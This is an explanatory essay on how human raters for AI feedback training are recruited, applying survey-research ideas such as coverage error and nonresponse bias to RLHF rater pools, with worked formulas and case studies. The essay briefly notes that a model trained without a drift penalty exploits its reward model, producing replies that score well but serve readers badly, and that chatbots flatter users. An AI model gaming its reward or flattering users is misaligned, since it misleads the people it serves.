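# What opt-in survey panels and audience ratings teach about human feedback for AI

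## How people are recruited to rate AI outputs, and why survey research applies

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. A model at that stage can continue a document, but it may respond to a plain question with irrelevant web-page text. Companies correct this partly by paying people to judge which of the model's replies are better. They train the model on those judgments and collect more to check whether the next version has improved. Users also contribute when they press a thumbs-up button. The people whose judgments train or evaluate a model are its rating pool.

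Most people who rate AI outputs sign up themselves, usually for pay, after seeing an advertisement or joining a platform. Commercial survey firms fill their online panels in much the same way. Survey researchers have spent decades studying who stays out of these panels, who answers carelessly, who lies to collect the fee, and how much of the resulting error statistical adjustment can correct. Researchers who measure television and radio audiences have had similar problems with their own panels. Whether these problems matter for AI depends on how the ratings are used.

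### From a comparison to a trained model

Developers call the procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train the model on example answers until it can follow instructions. They then collect preference data, which record which of two or more outputs a person judged better. They use these data to fit a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number, higher for replies that a rater would probably prefer. Finally, the language model generates replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

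The reward model usually rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians. If reply A has the score r_A and reply B the score r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −log P(chosen over rejected) across all comparisons.

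Suppose 100 raters compare a blunt reply (A) with a gently worded one (B), and 73 choose A. The best-fitting difference between the replies' reward scores is ln(73/27), or about 1.0, so scores of 1 and 0 would fit as well as 6 and 5. If 100 other people compared the same replies and only 40 chose A, the difference would be ln(40/60), or about −0.4, and the training that follows would push the language model towards B. The reward score summarizes what one group of people chose, much as a poll result does.

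In practice, a pair of replies seldom gets 100 raters. To save money, Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) collected only one contractor's judgment for most comparisons in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. The reward model can then estimate the group's preferences only by combining judgments across similar prompts, and one contractor's habits can be mistaken for those preferences. The contractors ranked four to nine replies at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, all from one person in one sitting, so a dataset contains far fewer independent judgments than comparisons.

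The last step has a brake built into it. Developers maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y a reply, π the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two have drifted apart, and β sets the price of drifting. Without the penalty the language model tends to find replies that score well and serve the reader badly, because the reward model is only a stand-in for the raters. The penalty limits that kind of exploitation. It does nothing about raters who were the wrong people to ask. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings on about 33,000 prompts and then ran 256,000 rounds of training against the reward model with no person in the loop, so whatever was peculiar to the raters had plenty of chances to take effect.

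A later shortcut, direct preference optimization, trains the language model on the recorded choices without a separate reward model, but it depends just as heavily on the people who made those choices.

### Samples, panels and meters

Survey researchers start with the target population, the people whose views or behaviour the data are meant to describe. In a probability sample, which statistical agencies use for figures like the unemployment rate, every member of that population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Researchers can therefore calculate the likely size of the sampling error, at least as long as the people selected agree to take part, but fewer of them now do.

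An opt-in panel is a standing pool of people who signed up to answer surveys, usually for pay. Market researchers, pollsters and academics running experiments use these panels because they are quick and cheap. Nobody knows how likely a given adult was to end up in one, so any margin of error depends on the assumption that the volunteers resemble everyone else once the researcher has adjusted for traits such as age and sex.

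That assumption sometimes holds up well. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a short course for survey researchers, reproduces a 2016 Pew Research Center comparison of survey estimates with 20 benchmark figures. Among the samples shown, the best opt-in sample was off by an average of 5.8 percentage points and the worst by 8.1. Pew's own panel, recruited by probability methods, was off by 7.8. A buyer evidently cannot judge a panel's accuracy from its recruitment method alone.

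Audience-measurement panels estimate how many people saw or heard a programme, which broadcasters and advertisers need to know because the figure sets the price of airtime. A research firm recruits households and either attaches a meter to the television or asks people to keep a diary. The meter records what the set is tuned to, and in many systems viewers press a button to register who is in the room. The diary depends on people remembering what they watched or listened to and bothering to write it down. Some firms draw the first list of households as a probability sample, but households can refuse, and those that accept have to keep pressing the button or filling in the diary.

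Rating pools sit closest to the opt-in panel. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter make the connection directly: the platforms that supply crowdworkers for labelling are often opt-in, and they recruit in similar ways to opt-in surveys. (Gordon works for one of them, Prolific.)

### Total survey error

Survey methodologists organise their worries with a framework called total survey error, a list of all the stages at which an estimate can go wrong. It has two branches. Representation concerns who answers, and measurement concerns whether the answers are right. A perfect sample of people who misread the question gives a bad estimate, and so does a set of careful, honest answers from the wrong people. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter match the parts of the framework to labelling, the general term for having people attach judgments to data, roughly like this:

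| Source of error | In a survey | In labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does the question measure the concept? | Does the label reflect the concept? |
| Measurement error | Interviewers affect answers | Annotators affect labels |
| Coverage | The sampling list misses some people | The pool lacks some kinds of annotator |
| Sampling | Which people to select | Which annotators to employ |
| Participation | Willingness to respond goes with the answer | Willingness to label goes with the label |

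Besides a sample of people, labelling needs a sample of items for them to rate, which an ordinary opinion survey does not. Even ideal raters will teach a model little about grief if they see only coding questions.

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue for the parallel more fully in *Position*, a paper addressed to machine-learning researchers, but they concede several differences. Survey respondents answer many different questions and stop when the questions run out, whereas labellers see the same kind of item repeatedly and often decide when to quit. Surveys mostly ask people about themselves, while labellers mostly judge something outside themselves. Surveys are also used to estimate a share of the population, whereas labelled datasets are used to train models to predict labels for unlabelled items.

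The serious difference is in purpose. A developer could fairly argue that a training set does not have to mirror the public, so long as the model learns the right pattern. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter accept this for any single item but hold that the full set of items should still represent the population's views. The case for representation is stronger for preference data. Under the formula above, a Bradley-Terry model that fits the difference between two replies is estimating the share of the pool that prefers one of them, which is a survey estimate.

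The make-up of the pool matters more for some tasks than for others. Selection bias arises when people's reasons for taking part also influence their answers. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter imagine a cyclist, tired of cars parked in bike lanes, who eagerly signs up to label photographs of bike-lane violations and then sees violations where others see none. A labeller's background may matter little when telling cats from dogs, but it can affect judgments of tone or offence. The research they review found that conservative labellers flagged anti-Black language less often, and two studies found that models trained on labels from different groups, such as women and men, made different predictions. Neither of those studies trained a chatbot, so they support the mechanism but don't show how large the effect is in RLHF.

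Chew, Eckman, Kern and colleagues (2026) have since put the framework into equations in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. They adapt survey research's model of measurement error to split the variation in a set of labels into a part due to the item, a part due to the annotator and a remainder. A developer who knows the split can tell whether a disputed label reflects a hard case, a divided public or a tired worker, each of which calls for a different remedy.

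### The InstructGPT pool

The rater pool for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, is no longer current, but it is still the one outsiders can examine most closely. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a training-data supplier. OpenAI screened applicants on how well they spotted and handled sensitive material and how often their labels agreed with the researchers' own. It kept the team small so that researchers could answer questions in a shared chat room. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, was using crowdworkers for similar work at about the same time.

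A survey researcher would object to part of that screening, which chose respondents because they agreed with the people running the study. That makes sense for applying a rulebook, which was much of the job, but on matters of taste it removes dissent before data collection starts. Still, the screening does not seem to explain the high agreement. The trained contractors agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, while a second group from the same vendors, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3 percent of the time. If we ignore ties and assume that every pair of replies divided the pool in the same proportion, 73 percent agreement corresponds to a split of roughly 84 to 16. A single reward score combines the preferences of that sizeable minority with those of the majority.

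Public information about these contractors comes from a voluntary, anonymous questionnaire that 19 of them, fewer than half, completed. The description of the pool is therefore itself subject to nonresponse bias, and each respondent accounts for about five percentage points. Of those who answered, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. About three quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a degree.

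Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model had learned the preferences of particular groups: the contractors, who were paid and worked under instructions; the researchers who wrote those instructions; and the OpenAI customers whose prompts were used. The customers had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI's own employees. They wrote that the contractors were "clearly not representative of the full spectrum of people" whom the models would affect, and they did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences. They also found that InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions, and suspected this was partly because the instructions told raters to reward epistemic humility.

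The number of raters can also overstate how widely the work was shared. OpenAI used 56 contractors for *WebGPT* (2021), an earlier system that answered questions by browsing the web, and five of them supplied about half the data.

OpenAI did not keep up this level of disclosure. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers document their choices, found no further information about annotators for GPT-4 or the work that followed it.

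### Recruitment in 2026

Most developers now buy ratings through intermediaries. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supplied the early OpenAI projects, still sell human feedback. Prolific built its business serving academic researchers and offers pools meant to be representative. Newer brokers focus on recruiting people with credentials. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 alongside Surge, and describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, full-time employees working extra hours, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Pay can reach $150 an hour or more.

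Mercor's advertisement for a *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* shows how the filtering works. It offers $50 to $60 an hour for 10 to 20 hours a week of writing research questions, answers and evaluation materials for a leading AI lab. Applicants send a résumé, talk to an AI interviewer for about three minutes and complete a short paid assessment. They need a recent or current master's course, or work experience plus a bachelor's degree "from a prestigious institution". They also need a fairly recent Apple computer. Each condition may be reasonable for the project, but in survey terms each is also a coverage decision, and the computer requirement excludes many people for reasons unrelated to their judgment.

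Far more people join these platforms than are active on them, as in any opt-in panel. Mercor says its network holds more than five million experts, according to TrustList's funding notice *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. By the company's count, about 30,000 professionals work on the platform each week, the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"). If both figures are right, about 0.6 percent of the network works in a given week and supplies the ratings.

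凤凰网 profiles a former journalist, under the pseudonym Katya, who lost content-marketing work to AI and then joined Mercor. In her first project, several hundred people invented questions that users might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail the criteria that made the answer ideal. The client cancelled the project within days, and she never learned whose AI she was training or what the work was for. In her second project, she graded conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of them apparently Malaysians and Vietnamese practising their English, on whether the chatbot had followed instructions and used a suitable tone.

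Writing the criteria, which developers call rubrics, is the newer kind of work. A computer can check whether a program runs, but it has no comparable test for a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy, so companies pay professionals to write the criteria. Some of this work goes well beyond rating. Another Mercor advertisement, *Mathematics Domain Expert* on jobRxiv, is for senior mathematicians to write the problem specifications, reference solutions and proofs that "define what 'correct' looks like". These mathematicians don't need to be representative of a wider population. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter say that expertise matters more than representativeness for niche tasks in general.

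Ordinary raters still judge everyday conversations. In OpenAI's Project Lily, hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT prompts, and sometimes whole conversations, according to leaked documents reported by Cox (2026) in *Inside 'Project Lily'*. The contractors summarise what the user seems to want, then rate and critique a set of generated replies. Under the guidelines, replies should be accurate, clear and "appropriately warm", and the documents show contractors training the chatbot to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as a person. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

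Project Lily improves on InstructGPT in one respect, because its prompts come from a product with more than 900 million users rather than from a waiting list. But raters still have to guess what a stranger wanted. Survey researchers call this proxy reporting, as when one member of a household answers for another, and they trust it less for opinions than for facts. Contractors also choose their tasks from a dashboard. If some of them avoid medical conversations or seek them out, that changes whose judgment the model learns from on that subject, and the change would not show in the overall make-up of the pool.

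Buyers have little time to check such things. Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data, worth around $500,000, as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with much of the early material thrown away while the two sides settle the instructions. The schedule is tight because the comparisons should use outputs from a model similar to the one being trained, and they become less useful as that model changes. Many survey organisations, by contrast, spend weeks or months testing a questionnaire before they start collecting data.

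### What machines now rate

Much of this work no longer needs a person. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more in 2026, and sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. In Constitutional AI, the AI-feedback method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares two replies using a written principle, and training then proceeds as it would with human choices. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, developers can drop preferences and reward the model for correct answers. This approach, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has taken a fast-growing share of training effort since late 2024. Rubrics extend part of it to other fields, with an AI grader marking each reply against a list of criteria written by a person or another model.

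Lambert judges that AI-written examples have largely replaced human ones for teaching a model to follow instructions, except on the hardest problems. For preference data, academic studies find that AI judgments work about as well as human ones, but the leading companies still buy human judgments and regard them as a competitive advantage. Nobody outside those companies knows how much of each they use. In evaluation, AI judges do most of the scoring, while people still build the tests and decide the reference answers.

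Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI data are consistent and biased. A survey researcher would add that human ratings have little bias only if the right people give them, which a pool of volunteers does not ensure. The choice of judge also matters when the judges are AI models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), which borrows its approach from total survey error, examined scores on 141 safety test items from a panel of three AI judges. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in the scores, and the wording of the prompt accounted for less than half a percent.

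Human ratings still matter where there is no answer key and the standard is what people want, such as in tone, warmth, when to refuse, and how much to flatter. They also matter on tasks at the limit of what models can do, where an AI grader may be no better informed than the model it is grading. Each person's judgment can also affect more replies now than it did in 2022. An InstructGPT contractor who preferred long answers influenced one comparison at a time, but when a contractor writes that preference into a rubric, the AI grader applies it to every reply it scores.

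## Deciding whom the ratings should speak for

A thousand respondents can give a good estimate of what registered voters think but a bad one of what all adults think, so a pollster has to name the target population before anyone can judge the sample. Developers who collect ratings seldom name one. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) say the organisation that builds an application should state whose preferences it has included and how it weighs them. Eckman and colleagues ask what the target population for labelling is but don't answer the question.

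A developer could reasonably want ratings to represent the product's users, the adults of a country, everyone the product might affect, or its own staff. Even the more careful public projects have chosen different populations. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, matched their British and American samples to the census. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, set out to match the people in each country who use generative AI. A retired teacher who has never used generative AI belongs to the first population but not the second, so leaving out people like her would be a fault only in the first dataset.

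### What the raters are for

The choice depends on why a developer should defer to a rater. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, gives three possible reasons, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, raters stand in for the designers, who would judge every reply themselves if they had the time. A rater who disagrees with the designers has made a mistake, so the developer should hire people who are good at reproducing the designers' answers and drop those who are not. A demographically lopsided pool is not a defect on this view. Coyne puts InstructGPT, which screened raters for agreement, in this category.

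When ratings are used as evidence, raters know something the designers don't. If they know a fact, such as whether a drug dose is safe, the developer needs people with the relevant knowledge. If they know what a community thinks, the developer needs a representative sample of that community, or perhaps a few people who know its opinions unusually well. Coyne reads Anthropic's early work as using ratings this way, because Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not screen them for agreement.

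When raters have authority, they settle the matter much as a jury or a small legislature does, and the designers have reason to comply even when they think the raters are wrong. Coyne requires that the raters be a random or representative selection of the public and that the company have agreed to be bound by their decisions. Commercial pools will have trouble meeting either condition, because their members are self-selected and companies rarely agree to be bound by their contractors' decisions.

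| What raters do | Who belongs in the pool | Is disagreement a warning sign? | Coyne's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who reproduce the designers' answers | Yes | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? |
| Give evidence about a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | Yes | Is this medication dosage correct? |
| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of its opinion | No | Is it offensive to repeat words from popular songs? |
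| Exercise authority for the public | A random or representative sample | No | Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election, or decline? |

The assignments in the last column are open to dispute. Coyne gives questions of style to the designers, partly because the product is theirs. That may entitle them to choose the tone, but which tone customers like is a question for a survey, and Coyne allows for a mixture there.

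Projects get into trouble when developers want two of these things at once. Screening raters for agreement defeats the purpose if they are supposed to report community standards. Vague instructions cause a similar problem. If raters are told to check that a reply is "helpful, truthful, and harmless", one will guess at company policy, another will consult her conscience, and a third will imagine what her neighbours think. The reward model then learns from a mixture of answers to three different questions. Developers may also be tempted to advertise raters as the voice of the public while still overruling them, which shifts some of the blame for bad outputs without giving up any control.

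### The case for skill

The best objection to the comparison with surveys is that much rating work has nothing to do with opinion. Some contractors apply a written policy, and others check code or medical advice. A random sample of adults would be the wrong group to check a drug dose. The objection applies to a growing share of rating work as programs and professionally written rubrics take over.

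The objection is right about the purely factual part of a judgment, and Coyne's scheme can accommodate it. But a single rating often covers more than one thing. A reply can give the correct dose and still bury the warning in the sixth paragraph. A doctor can say whether the dose is right, but whether the warning will be understood depends on the patients. If the doctor gives only an overall preference between two replies, that preference mixes the two judgments. Coyne's remedy is to split the rating into separate questions and recruit different people for each. This costs more, and somebody still has to decide how much each answer counts.

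Selecting for skill also changes who remains in the pool. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) built the POPQUORN dataset from 45,000 judgments by 1,484 Americans on Prolific, in samples matched to the US population on sex, age and race. In one task, 459 people answered reading questions by highlighting the relevant words in a passage. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with a reference answer. After adjusting for differences between questions, people with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher than people with a high-school education, and people aged 50 to 54 scored 0.12 higher than those aged 18 to 25. Black raters scored 0.09 lower than Asian raters, and Hispanic raters scored 0.15 lower than Asian raters. Pei and Jurgens link the racial gaps to unequal schooling and economic opportunity.

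A developer who used such a test to admit the best readers would get an older, more educated and racially different pool. That may be acceptable when the task requires accurate reading. It becomes a problem if the same people also judge tone or offensiveness, because the developer would then be choosing whose opinions to count partly by how well they read. The answer key can also be wrong. When Pei and Jurgens examined 50 questions on which a crowd answer did not fully match the reference, they found eight where the crowd was right and the reference was wrong. A qualification test scored against that key would have penalised people for answering those eight correctly.

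Raters' knowledge can come from experience as well as training. Eckman and colleagues give the example of a mostly straight group of raters marking anti-gay tweets as safe. Coyne distinguishes diversity from representativeness. If a group makes up 2 percent of the population, a representative pool of 100 would include two of its members, which is right for estimating an average but far too few to learn what that group notices. To discover harms, a developer should recruit members of the group well beyond their share of the population.

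### People who cannot get in

Once a developer has named a target population, some of its members will turn out to have no way into the pool. Coverage error is the error this causes. It differs from nonresponse, where people could have taken part and didn't. For an average or a percentage, its size is

coverage error = share of the target population shut out × (result among those who can enter − result among those who cannot)

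Suppose a rater pool admits only people who read English, and 30 percent of the target population doesn't. If 70 percent of English readers and 40 percent of everyone else prefer a blunt reply, then 61 percent of the target population prefers it. Ratings from the pool will put the figure at about 70 percent, and hiring more English readers won't remove the nine-point error.

Language requirements can exclude people even from projects that try hard to include them. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for a dataset called Community Alignment. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. But the instructions were in English, and the vendor screened raters for some knowledge of English, partly so that its staff could audit their written explanations, which meant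 that a Brazilian who spoke only Portuguese could not rate replies in Portuguese.

The requirement probably contributed to the pool's high level of education. In France, half the raters had at least some postgraduate study, and fewer than 7 percent had no education beyond secondary school. People over 55 struggled with the rating software, and some needed help by video call. This age group made up about 4 percent of the Indian raters.

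The Indian pool was also 69 percent male, apparently because of uneven completion rates rather than poor coverage. The vendor could usually invite the intended mix of people, but some groups completed the work at lower rates than others. Zhang and colleagues ran a second round of recruitment aimed at the missing groups, then selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. They gave up on balancing education and warn against treating the subset as fully representative. The subset also still included only people who had passed the English screen.

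The recruitment platform also limits which countries and people a sample can cover. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, which could supply census-matched samples only for Britain and the United States. They opened 33 separate national studies in other countries where Prolific had more than one eligible worker, and set quotas so that the countries with the most workers would not dominate. The participants were born in 75 countries, but they all spoke English and leaned White, Western and educated. The number of countries is weak evidence of coverage, since the few people a platform can reach in one country may have more in common with those it reaches in others than with their own neighbours.

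Commercial pools add conditions, such as a prestigious degree and a recent Apple computer, both listed in Mercor's advertisement. By the formula above, these exclusions do harm only if the excluded people would have rated differently.

### How much the ratings depend on the raters

Different groups of raters sometimes give different scores, though often by less than the debate suggests. In POPQUORN's test of offensiveness, 262 people each rated 50 Reddit comments from 1 to 5, and each comment received about nine ratings. Pei and Jurgens then estimated the effect of each trait, controlling for the other traits and for the comment being rated. Compared with Asian raters, Black raters scored comments 0.18 points higher and White raters 0.10 points lower. People aged 60 to 64 scored comments 0.31 points higher than the youngest group. Scores did not differ detectably by education or, contrary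 to some earlier studies, between men and women.

Education did matter when 506 raters judged how polite some work emails were. Those with college or graduate degrees gave scores about 0.14 points lower than those with a high-school education. So a trait that doesn't affect ratings on one question can still affect them on another.

The group differences are probably less certain than they look, because the analysis accounts for differences between comments but not for the habits of individual raters, each of whom supplied dozens of ratings. The age results for offensiveness are oddly uneven. People aged 55 to 59 scored like the youngest group, while those just above them in age had the largest gap of any age group. A few severe raters could produce that pattern.

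Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with the scores that earlier raters had given the same comments. White raters' averages correlated with the earlier scores at 0.66, and Black and Asian raters' at about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens infer that the earlier raters were probably mostly White. They may be right, but a sample matched to the US population has many more White members, so White raters' averages are less noisy. That would raise their correlation with the earlier scores whoever the earlier raters were.

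Later work has mostly found that demographics do little to predict how a particular person will rate. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) added components for traits such as age and gender to a model that predicts individual raters' labels, and found no significant improvement. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education together accounted for only a limited part of the differences between raters. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that across three datasets, including POPQUORN, no single trait explained more than 6.2 percent of the variation in how people labelled the same item. In POPQUORN the maximum was 2.6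 percent. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

Small percentages of this kind can hide large differences between groups, so they don't show that the make-up of a pool hardly matters. If 55 percent of one group and 45 percent of another group of equal size call a comment offensive, a pollster would consider that ten-point gap well worth reporting. Yet group membership explains only 1 percent of the variation between individuals (0.05² / 0.25), and members of the same group agree just one percentage point more often than members of different groups. In this simple case the share explained is the square of the gap, so 6.2 percent would correspond to a gap of about 25 points.

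Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting each judgment into three parts:

judgment = how people in general see the text + how the rater's group departs from that + the rater's own quirks

Averaging over n people divides the variance from individual quirks by n, but it doesn't reduce the difference that the group shares from other people. In a test of this, language models predicted ratings with and without a description of the rater. The description did not consistently improve predictions for individuals. For whole populations, it cut the average squared error from 0.120 to 0.075 in models that had been trained for the task and told to reason about the rater's background.

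By the same arithmetic, if men and women differed by ten points on a question, balancing a pool that was 69 percent male to match an evenly divided population would correct an error of 1.9 points. Moderate imbalances in sex or age cause moderate errors. Serious errors are more likely when a group is almost entirely excluded or when groups differ widely on the question. According to *Beyond Demographics* (2025), these differences seem to be widest when the content concerns the rater's own group, as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic comments.

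PRISM tests what happens when some people choose an AI model for others. Its participants held 8,011 conversations on subjects they chose, starting each by scoring replies from up to four of 21 models. Kirk and colleagues drew small groups from the British and American samples, let each group select the model it rated highest on average, and checked how well that model suited everyone else. Groups of 10 or 20 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that the population liked less. Groups of 100 American men chose worse for the population as a whole than representative groups of 100 Americans did. Groups of 100 White Americans chose slightly better for the population as a whole than the representative groups, but worse for people who were not White, a loss that an overall average would have concealed.

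The model rankings also changed with the sample. One model rose seven places among African participants, and another fell seven among Asian participants. Some of this variation is probably noise, since even random groups of 100 people gave unstable rankings. Even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45 percent chance of being a person's favourite among the four on offer, so no choice of raters could have produced a model that suited everyone.

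### Whose views reach the model

None of this proves that a trained model takes on its raters' opinions. The best-known attempt to look for such an effect is OpinionQA, which Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built from 1,498 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. They put the questions to nine models as multiple choice and recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer. They then compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. For a question with N ordered answers, the score was

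1 − (distance between the two sets of answers) / (N − 1)

where the distance is the average number of steps along the scale by which one set of answers must move to match the other. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale and the model always gives the next option down, the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

Training with human feedback moved an OpenAI model further from both very conservative and very liberal Americans, especially the conservatives. The untuned model, davinci, scored 0.77 with both groups, while the tuned version, text-davinci-003, scored 0.66 with the very conservative and 0.71 with the very liberal. This is partly because the tuned model put nearly all its probability on one answer (more than 99 percent approval of Joe Biden, for example), whereas real groups are divided. Across the models, tuning shifted the closest match towards liberal, educated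 and wealthy people. Every model was a poor match for people over 65, Mormons and the widowed.

OpinionQA can't show that the raters are responsible, because it can't separate their influence from that of the researchers' instructions or the training method. Multiple-choice answers may also differ from what a model says in ordinary conversation. To address this second problem, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 newer models everyday questions, such as how to talk to one's mother, and classified their free-form replies. The polling firm YouGov showed the same questions to 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from five countries. Respondents chose among four replies, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones, or a concern with security or self-expression.

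People differed widely within each country but little between countries. The models' English replies clustered in the secular, self-expressive corner, where only 41 percent of the respondents fell. This agrees with OpinionQA's broad finding that models' views match some people's more closely than others'. However, the 41 percent figure calls for caution because it excludes every occasion on which a respondent picked the fourth reply, an ordinary one from Meta's Llama model. Americans picked that reply 61 percent of the time and Indians 35 percent, so many people evidently like the default well enough, whatever values it expresses.

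The study also exposed a limit that applies to any pool of raters, who can choose only among the replies they are shown. In 60 to 80 percent of cases, a set of four replies from the same model contained no traditional reply, or none that stressed security. Even a perfectly representative pool could not have expressed a preference for the missing kind. Zhang and colleagues found that they could reduce the problem by asking one model to write several replies at once that reflect diverse values, and they used this method for Community Alignment. It raised the share of sets with at least one traditional reply from 15 to 60 percent. In their training experiments, which used an AI judge in place of human raters, models barely learned a requested set of values from ordinary replies but mostly learned it from the more varied ones.

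## Recruiting raters and finding out who declines

Many people who could join a rating pool ignore the advertisement, and others apply and then drift away. Like coverage error, this nonresponse biases the ratings only if the missing people would have rated differently, and the formula has the same form:

nonresponse bias = share who don't take part × (result among those who do − result among those who don't)

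Suppose a company invites 10,000 users to compare a long, detailed reply with a short one, and 4,000 prefer the detailed reply while 6,000 prefer the short one. People who like detail are also more willing to do the work, so 20 percent of them accept (800 people), against 10 percent of the others (600 people). Among the 1,400 raters, 57 percent prefer the detailed reply, compared with 37 percent of the 8,600 decliners. The bias is the share who declined times the difference between the two groups, 0.86 × (57.1 − 37.2), or about 17 percentage points. The reward model would learn a score difference of about 0.3 in favour of the detailed reply, whereas ratings from everyone invited would have put it at about −0.4. Training would therefore push the language model towards detailed replies, although most of the invited users prefer the short one.

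A more general version gives each person a probability of taking part, called the response propensity and written ρ:

nonresponse bias ≈ Cov(ρ, y) / average of ρ

Here y is the person's answer, 1 for the detailed reply and 0 for the short one. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when people who would answer 1 are more likely to take part. In the example, the average propensity is 0.14 and the covariance is 0.08 − 0.14 × 0.40 = 0.024. Dividing the covariance by the average propensity gives the same 17 points.

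This version makes it easier to see what better recruitment would achieve. If the company raises the pay and both acceptance rates double, to 40 percent for people who like detail and 20 percent for the others, the response rate doubles too, but 57 percent of the raters still prefer the detailed reply. If the higher pay raises acceptance only among people who like detail, to 30 percent, while the others stay at 10, the response rate rises from 14 to 18 percent and the bias grows to 27 points. If everyone accepted at a rate of 10 percent, the pool would be smaller than in any of these cases but would have no bias.

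### The Literary Digest poll

Textbooks usually present the most famous case of nonresponse bias as a case of bad coverage. In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine that had correctly predicted the winner of every presidential election since 1924, mailed about 10 million straw ballots and got nearly 2.4 million back. In those ballots, the Republican, Alf Landon, led President Franklin Roosevelt by 54 percent to 41. Roosevelt won with 61 percent. Most of the addresses came from telephone directories and car registrations, and George Gallup and other rival pollsters blamed the magazine's list for leaving out the poor.

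A Gallup survey in May 1937 asked people whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and whether they had sent it in. The political scientist Peverill Squire analysed the answers in 1988 and concluded that Roosevelt would have led if everyone on the mailing list had replied. He roughly estimated that the list accounted for 11 points of the error and nonresponse for 7.

Lusinchi (2012), in *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, reversed that ranking, finding that nonresponse contributed more to the error than the list did. Of the people in Gallup's survey who remembered getting a ballot, 64 percent said they had returned it, but the true figure was 24 percent. After correcting for this overreporting, Lusinchi estimated Roosevelt's share of the two-party vote at 56.6 percent among everyone on the list, compared with 62.5 percent in the election and 42.9 percent in the returned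 ballots. The list therefore accounts for 5.9 points of the error and nonresponse for 13.7. The formula also gives 13.7 points for nonresponse, because 76 percent did not reply and Roosevelt's support was 18 points lower among people who replied than among those who didn't.

These estimates depend on the memories of 764 people and on an assumption about how to correct the figures for nonrespondents. But the *Digest* also polled between a third and all of the registered voters in three cities. Car and telephone ownership could not have skewed those lists, and Landon led in those polls too.

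Landon's supporters returned nearly a third of their ballots and Roosevelt's about a fifth. The gap appeared among people who owned both a car and a telephone and among people who owned neither, but it was statistically clear only for those who owned both. Lusinchi thinks many of Landon's supporters replied to register their anger at Roosevelt's New Deal. Similarly, people might join a rating pool because they have strong feelings about how chatbots behave.

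### The viewers Nielsen did not measure

The *Digest* never went back to the people who had ignored its ballots, but television researchers did so in a study of the panels Nielsen uses to measure American audiences. The Council for Research Excellence, a Nielsen-funded group of researchers who work for Nielsen's clients, spent $2.1 million on the study. *Measuring the Unmeasured Television Viewer*, by Miller and Shagrin, describes how Nielsen and the research institute RTI International gave the same 100-item questionnaire to households that had cooperated with Nielsen and households that had not.

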